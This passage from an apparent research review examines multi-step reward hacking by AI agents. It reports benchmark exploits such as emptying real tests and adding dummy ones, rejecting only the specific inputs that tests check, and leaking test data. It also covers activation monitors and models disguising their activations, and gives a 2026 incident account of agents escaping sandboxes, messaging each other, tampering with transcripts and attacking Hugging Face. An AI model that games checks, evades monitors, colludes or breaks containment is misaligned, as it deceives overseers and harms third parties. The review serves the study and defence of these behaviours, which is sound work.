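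Much more often, an agent fails because it writes each feature separately and never makes the features work together. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from joining tables. Zhao and colleagues say that this isn't deliberate hacking and that deliberate exploits were rare. A developer would reject the database, but an honest programmer with the same tests could have made the same mistake.

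Zhao and colleagues also measured a compiler that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The model had used a different set of tests, so it had no chance to game the benchmark. The compiler still had a gap of 14.5 points, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs. The researchers count this as reward hacking too, because the tests used in its development contained only valid programs. A simpler explanation is that the compiler was unfinished in a respect nobody had tested. Agents that worked without supervision had a median gap of 55 points on the same task, and some of that must also be unfinished work.

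The gap therefore can't be used as a hack rate. It grows with program size, which shows that passing visible tests is a poorer guide to quality in large projects, but most of the failures behind it aren't exploits, whether single-step or multi-step.

More rounds of revision don't reliably help. In *SpecBench*, an outer program repeatedly prompts the agent to revise its code and uses the visible test score to decide which version to continue from. In the compiler run, an earlier version was a genuine compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones, but the outer program selected the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

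In an earlier study, included as an appendix, Zhao and colleagues had agents speed up small routines for graphics processors. After 10 revisions, 26.4 percent of cases involved a routine that ran faster by itself but didn't speed up the larger program that used it. After 100 revisions, the share was 57.8 percent. They point out that one edit can introduce an exploit that later revisions build on. Longer optimization can therefore produce more hacking even if the hacks themselves don't require more steps.

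All the authors work at Weco AI, and three of them helped develop AIDE, the outer program that chose the lookup table. They have a professional interest in the subject, though this result doesn't make their product look good.

### When hacking starts

Planting a loophole removes most of the doubt about whether an agent used it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) puts text-based games inside a simulated file system and hides the solution, or source code with an exploitable bug, among the files. In the hidden-solution games, software flags the agent as soon as it opens the solution file. This check doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, but Roth and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish cheating from curiosity.

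In one experiment, three models played ten consecutive rounds of the word-guessing game Wordle and remembered the earlier rounds. They often played several rounds before first opening the solution file. Once they had opened it, they almost always did so again, a pattern Roth and colleagues call "addictive".

The late start matters for testing how hack rate varies with task length, because an evaluation that stopped after one round would have missed many of these hacks. But each hack consisted of finding and reading one file, so the result fits the view that longer runs give agents more chances to find a short exploit.

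The repetition is harder to interpret. An agent that remembers where the file is can read it again with little effort, whether or not hacking has become a habit. Differences between models would also produce the same figures. If one model hacks in 80 percent of rounds and another never hacks, the overall rate is 40 percent and the rate after a first hack is 80 percent, even though neither model has changed its behaviour. To show that one hack causes the next, researchers would have to compare agents that remember the first hack with otherwise identical agents that don't.

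Hacks can start early. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026), a follow-up, planted the solution and the tests in a folder called "admin" in 89 realistic command-line tasks. In 160 runs that included a hack, half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of the run. The folder was easy to find, so an agent exploring its surroundings would come across it early. When hacking starts may therefore depend more on how well the environment conceals the loophole than on how long the agent works.

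The Wordle researchers also varied the difficulty of the hack, and theirs is the only one of these studies to lengthen the exploit while keeping the task the same. At the easiest setting, the prompt gives the solution's location. At harder settings, the solution file sits deeper among decoys. At the hardest, the solution is encrypted and the key is in a separate folder. The encrypted file and the key are useless without each other, so using them is a multi-step hack in the strict sense.

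Roth and colleagues report that agents hacked less as the hack became harder. This agrees with the earlier calculation that exploits that require many steps should be rare until models are capable enough to find them.

### What hardening removes

In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, hardening cut exploits from 6.5 percent of runs to 0.8 percent. The models still completed about as many tasks, 82.8 percent compared with 83.2 percent before. Thaman tried four measures separately and then together:

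| Measure | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| No hardening | 6.5% |
| Random names or markers in intermediate files | 5.2% |
| Removing the grader's files from the agent's reach | 4.1% |
| Checking that the agent really did each task | 4.4% |
| Stricter parsing and write-protected grading files | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

If each measure removed its share of exploits independently, all four together would leave about 1.3 percent. The actual figure is slightly lower, at 0.8 percent, which suggests that the measures block somewhat different exploits. Thaman says the measures are technically simple but rare in public benchmarks, and that the unhardened version copies common practice instead of adding weaknesses on purpose.

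This is the best measurement so far of what repairs achieve, but it doesn't show whether exploits in long chains survived the repairs more often than those in short ones, which is the comparison that matters most here. The appendices break the effect down by measure, not by chain length.

The average is compatible with a large difference between single tasks and chains. The main experiment used 240 single tasks and 35 chains per model. If the hardened runs had the same mix, a rate of 0.8 percent would be about two exploits per model. If all of those occurred in chains, about 6 percent of chains would contain an exploit. The published figures don't rule out this extreme case.

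*SWE-Marathon* gives agents two to ten hours for each of its 20 programming tasks. Its developers went much further in closing loopholes. Before release, they told agents to cheat, examined the results, and patched 12 exploits. They also hid tests and reference solutions, checked whether agents had altered the grading tools, and restricted internet access on some tasks.

A language model acting as judge found exploit-like actions in 13.8 percent of 1,300 attempts. In 132 attempts (10.2 percent), the agent included an exploit in the work it submitted, and none of these attempts earned a reward.

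One of these exploits nearly meets the definition of a multi-step hack. The task was to rewrite Kubernetes, a large system for running software across many machines, in another programming language. Passing required at least 3,000 successful tests and no failures. After about 25 steps, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro decided it couldn't do the job honestly. It wrote a build script that emptied the real tests and added 3,005 dummy ones. The verifier restores the original tests before grading, but the script would run after that and change them again.

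The plan needed both halves, because too few tests would have passed without the dummy tests, and some of the real tests would have failed if the agent hadn't emptied them. But both halves fit in one script, so an agent could carry out the exploit in a single step. *SWE-Marathon* lists it among exploits that took 30 to 40 steps or more, but many of those steps seem to be work the agent did before it decided to cheat. Checks on the tests and build tools stopped this exploit and others like it.

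The most sophisticated exploit came about 1,500 steps into a task on WebAssembly, a format for programs that run in web browsers. The agent was supposed to write a general check for invalid programs. Instead, it wrote code that recognised the programs the tests required it to reject, and rejected only those. This would have been hard to detect by scanning the source code. The exploit failed because the verifier had a defence that doesn't require anyone to foresee the trick. It rebuilt the tests from the specification before grading, so the stored answers no longer matched.

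These results favour the view that developers can repair environments well enough to stop long exploits, at least in closed programming tasks. But the finding that no exploit earned a reward is only limited evidence for this. *SWE-Marathon* counts an exploit as detected whenever the attempt earned nothing, which would include exploits that didn't work. A successful exploit that left no trace would have looked like an honest success, and the paper acknowledges that the number the judge missed hasn't been measured. Even for the kinds of exploit the judge did find, zero successes in 132 is compatible with a true success rate of about 2 percent.

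The study also had no unhardened version for comparison, so it can't show how much the defences achieved. Six authors, including the lead, work at Abundant, the company most involved in building the benchmark, and Abundant has an interest in showing that the checks work.

The study nearly tests how many exploits a team can list in advance. The developers had a record of 12 exploits from before release and 132 from the main experiment. If they had reported how many of the 132 matched one of the 12, and how many steps each exploit needed, readers could see whether longer exploits were harder to foresee.

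Most benchmarks have had less scrutiny. *Terminal Wrench*, by Bercovich and colleagues, collects 331 exploitable tasks and 3,632 exploit attempts. *SWE-Marathon* cites it for the finding that more than 15 percent of tasks in five command-line benchmarks had verifiers that agents could cheat. *SWE-Marathon* also cites FrontierSWE, a set of 17 long programming tasks from Proximal Labs, where agents evaded verifiers and fetched the original software from the internet. Ivan Bercovich also co-wrote *SWE-Marathon* and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, so these three papers aren't fully independent.

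In *SWE-Marathon*, attempted exploits used between 5 and 45 percent as many tokens as honest work on the same task, which gives agents a practical reason to keep trying them. If a developer makes the honest work longer without closing loopholes, cheating saves even more tokens.

### Prompts that don't name the exploit

Telling an agent not to cheat is cheaper than repairing its environment, but developers can't name an exploit they haven't thought of. Roth and colleagues tested how much this matters in the tasks with the "admin" folder, by adding instructions that gave away more or less about the loophole. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of runs with a hack fell as follows:

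| Added instruction | Runs with a hack |
|---|---|
| None | 34.5% |
| There may be a vulnerability, avoid it | 15.9% |
| There may be an information leak, avoid exploiting it | 5.7% |
| Don't access files with solutions or tests | 0.0% |
| Don't read the contents of the folder | 0.0% |

The first warning is the realistic one when the exploit is unknown, and it removed only about half of the hacks. It had a similar effect on the open model GLM-5.2, whose hacking rate fell from 44.9 to 25.0 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7 to 59.8 percent, but with fewer than 90 runs in each condition, the increase could be chance. Even when the instruction named the folder, Gemini read from it in 16.3 percent of runs.

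A general warning reduces hacking in most models but leaves many hacks, and a specific prohibition works much better. However, developers can only specifically prohibit exploits they already know about, and Farquhar and colleagues argue that patches have the same limit. The exploit here was to read a file, so this limit applies to very short exploits too.

Agents can also follow the wording of a prohibition but not its purpose. GLM-5.2 was told not to read the contents of the folder, but it had already run the solution script and reasoned that running it might be allowed.

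It is debatable whether some of the reads without a warning are hacks. Roth and colleagues say that a note in the folder marks it as off limits, but the text they print only explains what the files are for. In one such run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the work without them. Claude was not hiding anything, though a designer who wanted an independent solution would still reject the result.

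In the earlier study of games, Roth and colleagues similarly found that explicitly forbidding hacks reduced them in all five models but did not eliminate them. Telling a model that its existence depended on winning made little difference, and two models hacked less under this pressure.

Asking an agent to look for hacks in its own work has been less reliable. In the appendix to *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues had agents review their progress whenever their score improved. The share of hacks fell from 78.5 to 59.1 percent in the graphics tasks, but rose from 44.1 to 64.8 percent in scheduling and packing problems.

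### Stronger models

Benchmark results conflict on whether stronger models hack more. In *SpecBench*, models with better scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests. If the gap mostly measures unfinished work, stronger models would have smaller gaps because they finish more. The result provides little evidence about whether they would cheat less when they couldn't finish.

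In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, o3 solved more tasks than GPT-4o and hacked about 13 times as often. But Claude Opus 4.5 solved slightly more tasks than o3 and didn't hack at all on the standard tasks. In *SWE-Marathon*, GPT-5.5 submitted an exploit in 26 percent of attempts and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5 percent. Differences between developers' models are evidently large enough to hide any effect of ability on hacking rates.

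The choice of benchmark matters just as much. Roth and colleagues ran four models on two other tests. The models hacked between 78 and 100 percent of the tasks on ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass only by breaking the specification. They hacked at most 2 percent on EvilGenie, a set of programming problems that allow cheating. Of the four models, GLM-5.2 hacked most often in the tasks with the "admin" folder and least often on ImpossibleBench. Comparing a short benchmark with a long one therefore can't isolate the effect of length, because the kind of loophole could easily account for the difference.

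These studies cover models from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5, but none reports what share of each model's hacks needed several steps. The prediction that this share will grow as models improve is therefore still untested.

Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models built from the same base comes closest to isolating the effect of training. DeepSeek-V3 learned mainly from examples, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning. Thaman found exploits in 0.6 percent of V3's runs and 13.9 percent of R1-Zero's, with a similar difference in all four kinds of work. Thaman acknowledges that other parts of their training differed too, and the comparison doesn't vary the optimization horizon. But V3 solved nearly as many tasks as R1-Zero, so ability is unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference in hacking.

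## Whether long exploits are harder to detect and trace to a cause

Calling a long exploit hard to attribute can mean that it is hard to notice, to tell which steps mattered, or to find what in training taught it. Each problem requires a different method of investigation, and length most affects how hard it is to identify the steps that mattered.

### Whether an exploit occurred

The usual way to detect an exploit is a held-out check, a test of the work that played no part in the agent's reward. If a program passes the tests that earned the reward but fails others written from the same specification, something is wrong with it, however many steps the agent took. In the postage example, a check with a tolerance the agent can't edit would expose the constant function whether the agent set up the cheat in two steps or forty.

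A failed check can mean either that the agent cheated or that it just left the work unfinished, which was the difficulty with *SpecBench*. Wang and colleagues point out that a shortcut can also reach the right answer, so a passed check doesn't rule out cheating.

Researchers can remove the ambiguity by making honest success impossible, as in ImpossibleBench, where some tests demand two different outputs for the same input. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox et al., 2026) studied 103 attempts at such tasks, some as long as 120 turns, and found that 42 of the 103 ended in a hack. The method works for attempts of any length, but a developer can't corrupt the tests on work that customers need.

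Where no independent check exists, somebody has to read the log, and then length does matter.

### Which steps were decisive

Rerunning an attempt with one step changed can show whether that step was necessary for the outcome. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, use this idea to define a decisive error in a failed attempt. A step contains a decisive error if the attempt succeeds when that step's action is replaced with a correct one and the later steps are adjusted to follow correctly from it. If several steps qualify, they blame the earliest. The test can be reversed for a hack, where a step is decisive if replacing it with an honest action removes the false reward.

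This works less well when two steps matter only in combination. Suppose an agent has to train a model that predicts house prices, and its reward is the share of prices in a test set that the model gets nearly right. At step 4, the agent copies all the data files, including the test set, into a cache folder so they load faster. At step 17, it writes a training script that reads every file in the cache. Programmers routinely do both things, but together they let the model train on the prices it will be tested on.

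| | Script reads only the training file | Script reads the whole cache |
|---|---|---|
| Cache holds only training data | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Cache also holds the test set | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Undoing either step 4 or step 17 lowers the reward by 0.28, the agent's whole gain. Attributing that loss to each step gives a total of 0.56, twice what the agent gained. Adding either step alone to an honest run doesn't raise the reward, so by that measure neither step contributed anything. An investigator could average each step's contribution over the two orders in which the steps might be added, which assigns 0.14 to each, but any pair of steps that works only together would get the same even split. Blaming the earliest step would single out the copying only because it came first.

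A developer can stop the exploit by blocking either step, without deciding which one is responsible. Choosing a step to penalise in training is harder, because penalising either the copying or the script would teach the agent to avoid a useful habit.

Reruns also take more time as attempts get longer. Language models choose their actions partly at random, so a single rerun is weak evidence. Suppose the exploit recurs in 60 percent of reruns when the investigator leaves a step alone and in 40 percent when they change it. Telling these rates apart takes about 100 reruns of each version, and even then the investigator would miss the difference about one time in five. Testing every step of a 50-step attempt would take about 5,000 reruns. An attempt twice as long has twice as many steps to test, and each rerun takes about twice as long, so the total time grows roughly with the square of the attempt's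 length.

A more efficient search is to replay the first 25 of 50 steps, have an honest agent finish the task, and check whether the false reward still appears. About six rounds of halving would find the last necessary step, and a second search could look for an earlier one. But an honest agent that inherited the cache might well read all of it and complete the exploit by accident. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, add that replay-based methods need an environment that responds the same way every time.

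### Finding the responsible step by reading

Most investigators read the log instead. The studies of how well this works cover ordinary failures, such as wrong answers and unfixed bugs, not reward hacks.

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 logs in which teams of language-model agents failed to answer practical questions. Three experts spent a total of about 84 hours labelling the decisive step in each log, and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels. Nobody reran the attempts with a step corrected, so the labels record the experts' judgement. The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the same steps. It did best when it read each log one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found. With this method it matched the experts' label 14.2 percent of the time, compared with about 11.6 percent for random guessing.

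In the 58 logs from the most elaborate system, accuracy fell as the logs got longer and was close to zero for logs of 93 to 130 steps. Each of the five length bands held only about a dozen logs, so the exact shape of the decline isn't reliable. Requiring an exact match is also strict. When GPT-4o read each log all at once, it named the exact step about 4 percent of the time but came within five steps of it 43 percent of the time.

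*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) uses the same 58 logs alongside four other sets, and attributes the difficulty of locating exact steps in them to their length. Qi and colleagues found a similar decline with newer models. Existing methods found the responsible step in 35 to 50 percent of short logs but in fewer than 15 percent of the longest. The researchers' own method found it in a little over 20 percent of the longest logs.

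Failures are harder to trace in longer logs partly because there are more mistakes that could have caused them. In a sample of 50 failed attempts, Qi and colleagues counted an average of 7.6 mistakes per attempt, only one of which caused the failure. The agents later repaired 62 percent of the others.

But the kind of task matters nearly as much as length. These are the results when the researchers simply asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for the responsible step:

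| Source of the logs | Average steps | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, automatically generated teams | 9 | 47% |
| GAIA, general research questions | 29 | 31% |
| τ²-Bench, customer service | 29 | 53% |
| Zhang and colleagues, hand-built team | 52 | 21% |
| WebShop, online shopping | 52 | 32% |
| ALFWorld, simulated household tasks | 60 | 19% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, programming | 120 | 17% |

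The two sets with 29 steps differ by 22 percentage points, while the shortest and longest sets differ by 29 points. Comparing short customer-service logs with long programming logs would therefore greatly overstate the effect of length.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains even longer logs, from 1,140 failed attempts averaging 156 steps. In one, an agent planning a trip mistook a hotel's nightly price for the price of two nights. Later checks corrected a different amount in the budget but not the hotel price. The best existing method identified the exact step that caused the failure in 13.2 percent of the logs. A new method that retrieves suspicious passages and compares them with earlier instructions did so in 24.1 percent. Existing methods scored 30 to 36 percent on the 184 earlier logs, but the researchers warn that the two collections differ in tasks and workflows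 as well as length.

People also had trouble finding the cause. When two annotators labelled the same log for *LongRCA Bench*, they chose the same step 40.3 percent of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1 percent of the time. Some of the models' low scores must therefore come from disagreement about the right answer. Qi and colleagues' annotators also agreed less on long programming logs than on shorter customer-service logs (0.67 compared with 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement).

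Reward hacks could be harder to trace than these failures because a successful hack produces no failed test to prompt a search. The methods also look for a step that is wrong in itself. Qi and colleagues' method discards a suspected error unless it can quote both the words at fault and the instruction or fact they contradict. In the house-price example, copying the files and reading the cache may not contradict anything, so the method could easily miss both.

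Other hacks should be easier to trace than honest mistakes. For example, a reviewer is more likely to spot a script that empties the tests than a misread hotel price. None of these studies compares hacks with honest mistakes in logs of the same length, so they are evidence that long logs are hard to diagnose, but not that long exploits are harder to diagnose than honest mistakes.

A rough diagnosis may be enough for many purposes. Qi and colleagues wrote feedback on each failed attempt and let the agent try again. On airline customer-service tasks, feedback from a simple prompt raised the success rate from 78 to 88 percent, and feedback from their more accurate method raised it to 90. Some of the improvement may come from the second try alone. Still, the small difference between the two methods suggests that an agent can benefit from a diagnosis that doesn't name exactly the right step, and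 a developer repairing an environment might too.

### Signals inside the model

A monitor can also track the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Meek and colleagues took sentences in which Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, reasoned towards a hack, and sentences in which it decided against one. The difference between the two groups' average activations defines a direction. They scored each token for hacking by how far the model's activations pointed in that direction.

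The highest score in the run-up to an action predicted a hack better than the average score did. This is useful in long attempts, where a short episode barely changes the average. A 10-point rise lasting 100 tokens, for example, raises the average over an 80,000-token attempt by about 0.01 points. But relying on the highest score causes more false alarms as attempts get longer. If an honest turn has a 1 percent chance of setting off the alarm, 120 honest turns have a 70 percent chance of setting it off at least once. Meek and colleagues looked at short stretches of reasoning before each tool call, which avoids the dilution, but false alarms still add up over the attempt.

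This study found hacks in long attempts, but the hacks themselves were not necessarily long, so it isn't evidence about long hacks. Another model judged each edit to the code separately, and a typical hack was a function that counts how often it has been called and changes its answer accordingly. An agent can write such a function in one edit, even late in a long attempt. The study covers one model and gives no results by length. Its labels for hacking sentences also had an F1 score of only 0.78 against human labels, where 1 is perfect.

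Monitoring activations might help most with steps that look harmless. If the house-price agent had planned the leak from the start, its activations at step 4 might reveal the plan even if the copying did not. This wouldn't work if the agent had found the leak by accident, because there would be no plan to detect.

Meek and colleagues also used the score to prevent hacks without tracing them. Whenever the score rose above a limit during the model's reasoning, they adjusted the activations to lower it. With one setting, hacks fell from 27 to 3 percent of 60 attempts, and the model solved about as many uncorrupted problems as before. Written rules in the prompt similarly cut hacks to 2 percent, but adding one sentence that told the model to disregard such rules reversed most of that reduction.

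### Which training signal taught the exploit

To find out which environment taught an exploit, a developer can train the same starting model twice, repairing or leaving out one environment in the second run, and compare how often the two resulting models use the exploit. The computation required depends on the number of environments and hardly at all on the number of steps in the exploit. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) used 64 graphics processors for 160 hours to train the smaller of its two models. Repeating that run for each of 100 environments would take about a million processor-hours. Even then, the developer might not find the source, because if two environments each teach the exploit, removing either one barely changes how often the model uses it.

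Shorter runs take less compute, and *Lean4AgenticRL* includes a comparison of this kind, although it removes part of the reward instead of an environment. It divides each programming attempt into stages, such as finding a bug and testing the repair. The agent receives an outcome reward of 1 or −1 for the attempt, plus 1 or −1 for each stage depending on whether it met that stage's goals, which a language model partly judges. Some stages require the agent to fix and retry repeatedly. The agent could satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times without fixing anything.

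The stage reward looks too small to cause much trouble. In a failed attempt, a step earns

−1 + 0.2 × (stage reward)

which is −0.8 if the judge approves the stage and −1.2 if not. But the training method compares attempts at the same task, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose every attempt fails and the judge approves half of the steps. The average is then −1 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so training treats approved steps as +1 and the others as −1. The factor of 0.2 has cancelled out. On tasks that the agent never solves, impressing the judge is the only thing that training rewards.

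The researchers added symbolic checks, which are programmed rules that flag patterns such as repeated commands and commands that do nothing. A flagged step receives a reward of at most −1, however the judge rates it. The checks never add reward, so the agent can't increase its reward by gaming them.

A model trained without the checks repeated commands 66.8 percent more often than it had before training. With the checks, the repetition almost disappeared, and the model solved 56.0 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, compared with 49.4 percent without them. This is good evidence that the checks suppress the habit, though the training runs were short. To show that the stage reward taught the habit, the researchers would also need to count repeated commands after training on outcomes alone. The rules only detect patterns on the researchers' list, so the agent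 may have found others.

The repeated test command is a multi-step hack under Farquhar and colleagues' definition because no single run is suspicious, but several together look like repeated repair. A rule that compares each command with the previous one easily catches it. An exploit made of harmless steps can therefore be simple to detect once somebody has noticed the pattern, but this example doesn't show how often people will notice in time.

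### Training against a monitor

Training against a monitor can teach a model to conceal a behaviour instead of giving it up, as in the ransomware example. Meek and colleagues cite research in which models learned to disguise their activations from monitors, so they keep their own monitor out of the model's training.

Training against a monitor can favor disguised hacks over honest work whether a task takes one step or many. Suppose a hack gets a reward of 1, honest work gets 0.6, and the monitor subtracts 2 whenever it flags an attempt. If the monitor flags an obvious hack 90 percent of the time, the hack's average reward is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, and training discourages it. If the monitor flags a disguised version only 10 percent of the time, that version averages 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and training favors it over honest work.

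Length can still give the agent another way to hide if the monitor judges each step separately, because the agent can divide a suspicious action into parts that each look normal, like the copied files and the script. A monitor that reads the whole attempt could catch this, but it would face the same difficulties as people who read long logs. Agents might also learn single-step disguises first, since they are more likely to stumble on them.

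## Incidents and training reports from AI developers

AI developers have also recorded exploits that nobody had set up a test to elicit, in training runs and evaluations much larger than the experiments and benchmarks described so far. Some of these records are now public, and the most detailed are about an incident in July 2026 that involved hundreds of agents over several days.

### Short exploits in 2025

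*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is an early account from outside the AI companies. METR gave models from several developers tasks in programming and AI research, after trying the tasks on people and AI agents to make the tasks robust to cheating. The newest models still cheated, often successfully. METR reports that they changed the tests or the scoring code, obtained an existing answer that the scorer used for checking, or exploited other loopholes.

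An agent can do any of these things in a few steps, and a developer can prevent most of them by keeping the scoring files out of the agent's reach. It is more worrying that the models hadn't simply misread the task. When METR asked, they disavowed cheating and showed that they understood what users wanted.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Their findings appear in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

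The agents were working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. In each task, an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, which serves as proof that it got in. Under the instructions, only the specified flaw counted. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran each agent in a sandbox meant to isolate it from the internet and other agents. But the sandboxes shared a store of software packages, and the agents used it to post messages to one another.

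The main events, mostly from OpenAI's report, were:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in the package store asking for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store, and an internal team notices messages and forbidden internet access at about this time |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator access to the store |
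| 27 June | Staff trace an alert to this run but advise that it need not stop |
| 4–6 July | The store fails under the agents' activity, and OpenAI rebuilds it and blocks the known routes |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and connects it to the attack |

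Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the new board and about 700 joined the attack. Around 95 percent were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined in.

The 90 percent figure covers only agents that had already found the board, most of them while looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in total. If it launched 20,000, for example, the 700 that attacked another company were 3.5 percent of them.

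Participation in the attack rose quickly from about 20 percent of the agents on the board to over 90 percent after one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused because it judged the activity malicious. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting people, but none that actually alerted anyone.

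### What the agents wanted

At first the agents seemed to be looking for solutions that would let them pass the benchmark. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for these solutions, and OpenAI's August report also describes an attempt to find or steal them.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that most of the agents were trying to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could compute the right flag without breaking into anything. But they had read the benchmark's paper and expected the scorer to check their transcripts for how they got the flag, so they tried to fake a break-in. Some built easier versions of the target programs, while others tried to alter transcripts or the grading process. The agents hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would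 show how the scorer worked.

OpenAI wasn't running the check the agents feared. According to Wijk and colleagues, an agent could have got a perfect score by submitting the flag it had computed.

The agents' motives are less certain than the sequence of events. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 percent and solutions or transcripts for about 30 percent. The investigators didn't check these classifications closely, and say the two motives were often hard to separate.

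The scorer is still the better explanation overall, because many of the agents were confident that their task had no legitimate solution to steal. But even with access to the agents' reasoning, three experts couldn't establish the motives precisely. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, and the investigators used roughly $400,000 of computing credit to have AI agents search them. The investigators found several errors in that work and expect they missed others.

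### Altered transcripts

The agents also tampered with evidence a scorer might use. Some escaped their containers, which let them appear to run one command while running another. Wijk and colleagues found altered commands or outputs in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total. These were small, obvious tests of the technique. In their reasoning about tampering, the agents targeted the automated scorer, not people.

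This is a real example of early steps that could corrupt later evaluation. The investigators found no case in which it led to a false pass, and the setup steps were visible in the transcript. The agents also made little effort to hide their reasoning, which a scorer with the full transcript could have read.

The two reports seem to disagree about how far the tampering got. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues say agents altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both can be right only if the graders and monitors use different logs from those transcripts, or if OpenAI didn't count these small tests. Anyone who plans to catch long exploits by reading the log afterwards also has to keep the log out of the agent's reach.

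### Tasks that no model had solved

Impossible tasks were an important cause of the incident. OpenAI checked its past evaluations and found that 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22 percent) had never been solved by any model. These tasks made up 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks, or roughly 270 to 360, can't be solved using the named flaw. There are only 198 tasks that no model has solved, and some of those might just be very hard. Either the estimate is too high or models used other routes to produce correct flags for about 70 to 160 tasks that have no legitimate solution.

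Impossible tasks had caused trouble in training as well. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents, but it had no internet access. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the package store, and accidentally left a file there. Four days later, an agent that needed an unavailable protein database left the first note asking other agents for help. OpenAI hadn't meant to make either task impossible.

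Agents also became more likely to use the board as OpenAI allowed them more reasoning, possibly because longer runs gave them more chances to find it. Agents with impossible tasks had no honest way to finish early, so the effects of difficulty are hard to separate from those of running time.

A developer could remove much of this pressure by checking that every task has a solution, or by rewarding an agent for reporting that it can't find one. Neither fix requires predicting what an agent will do when it can't solve a task. But OpenAI points out that faults in its infrastructure and the scale of its training make it difficult to ensure that every task is solvable.

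### A plan nobody foresaw or a badly sealed test

The incident supports the case for a distinct risk because it combined credentials exposed on the internet with weaknesses in the package store, a customer's sandbox at a cloud company, and Hugging Face's own systems. OpenAI concludes that agents can combine weaknesses into routes that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately". This makes long exploits hard to list in advance.

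Second, OpenAI's attempted repair failed. On 5 and 6 July, the company removed a shared credential, blocked the vulnerable parts of the store and restricted the requests agents could make to it. It also wiped the old message board. Within about a day of the evaluations restarting, agents had found another route to the internet and another way to leave messages, using folder names. OpenAI says that the research model had been trained while the earlier board and internet access existed, so the patch removed the old route but not what the model had learned from using it.

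However, the patch left all the agents connected to the same store, and the store connected to the outside world. Stronger isolation would have blocked both the old route and the new one, even if nobody knew the details of either. It would also have made it harder to get the software packages that many tasks need.

OpenAI staff had seen signs of the danger before July. In May they saw agents exchanging messages and getting onto the internet, and in June they traced an alert to the ExploitGym agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't appreciate the significance of the messages at the time.

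The individual steps were also suspicious on their own. Agents used other people's credentials, uploaded malicious datasets and discussed this openly in their reasoning, so a monitor could have seen that something was wrong without understanding the whole plan. OpenAI says its current monitor, which reads models' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, though OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for.

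"Plan" may also be too strong a word. Some agents coordinated hundreds of others, but Wijk and colleagues found that many had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them. They hoped to find something useful and share it. The attack was highly adaptive, since each advance depended on what an earlier one had revealed, but it looks more like a long series of opportunities taken as they arose than a strategy worked out at the start.

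The attack was therefore possible mostly because isolation was weak. The patch's failure is better evidence for a distinct risk, because it shows that blocking known routes can be inadequate when an agent has the time and ability to look for others. It doesn't show that thorough isolation would also have failed.

### Whether this was multi-step reward hacking

Whether the agents' strategy meets Farquhar and colleagues' definition depends on which scorer one has in mind:

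| What the agent submits | Scorer the agents expected | Scorer OpenAI used |
|---|---|---|
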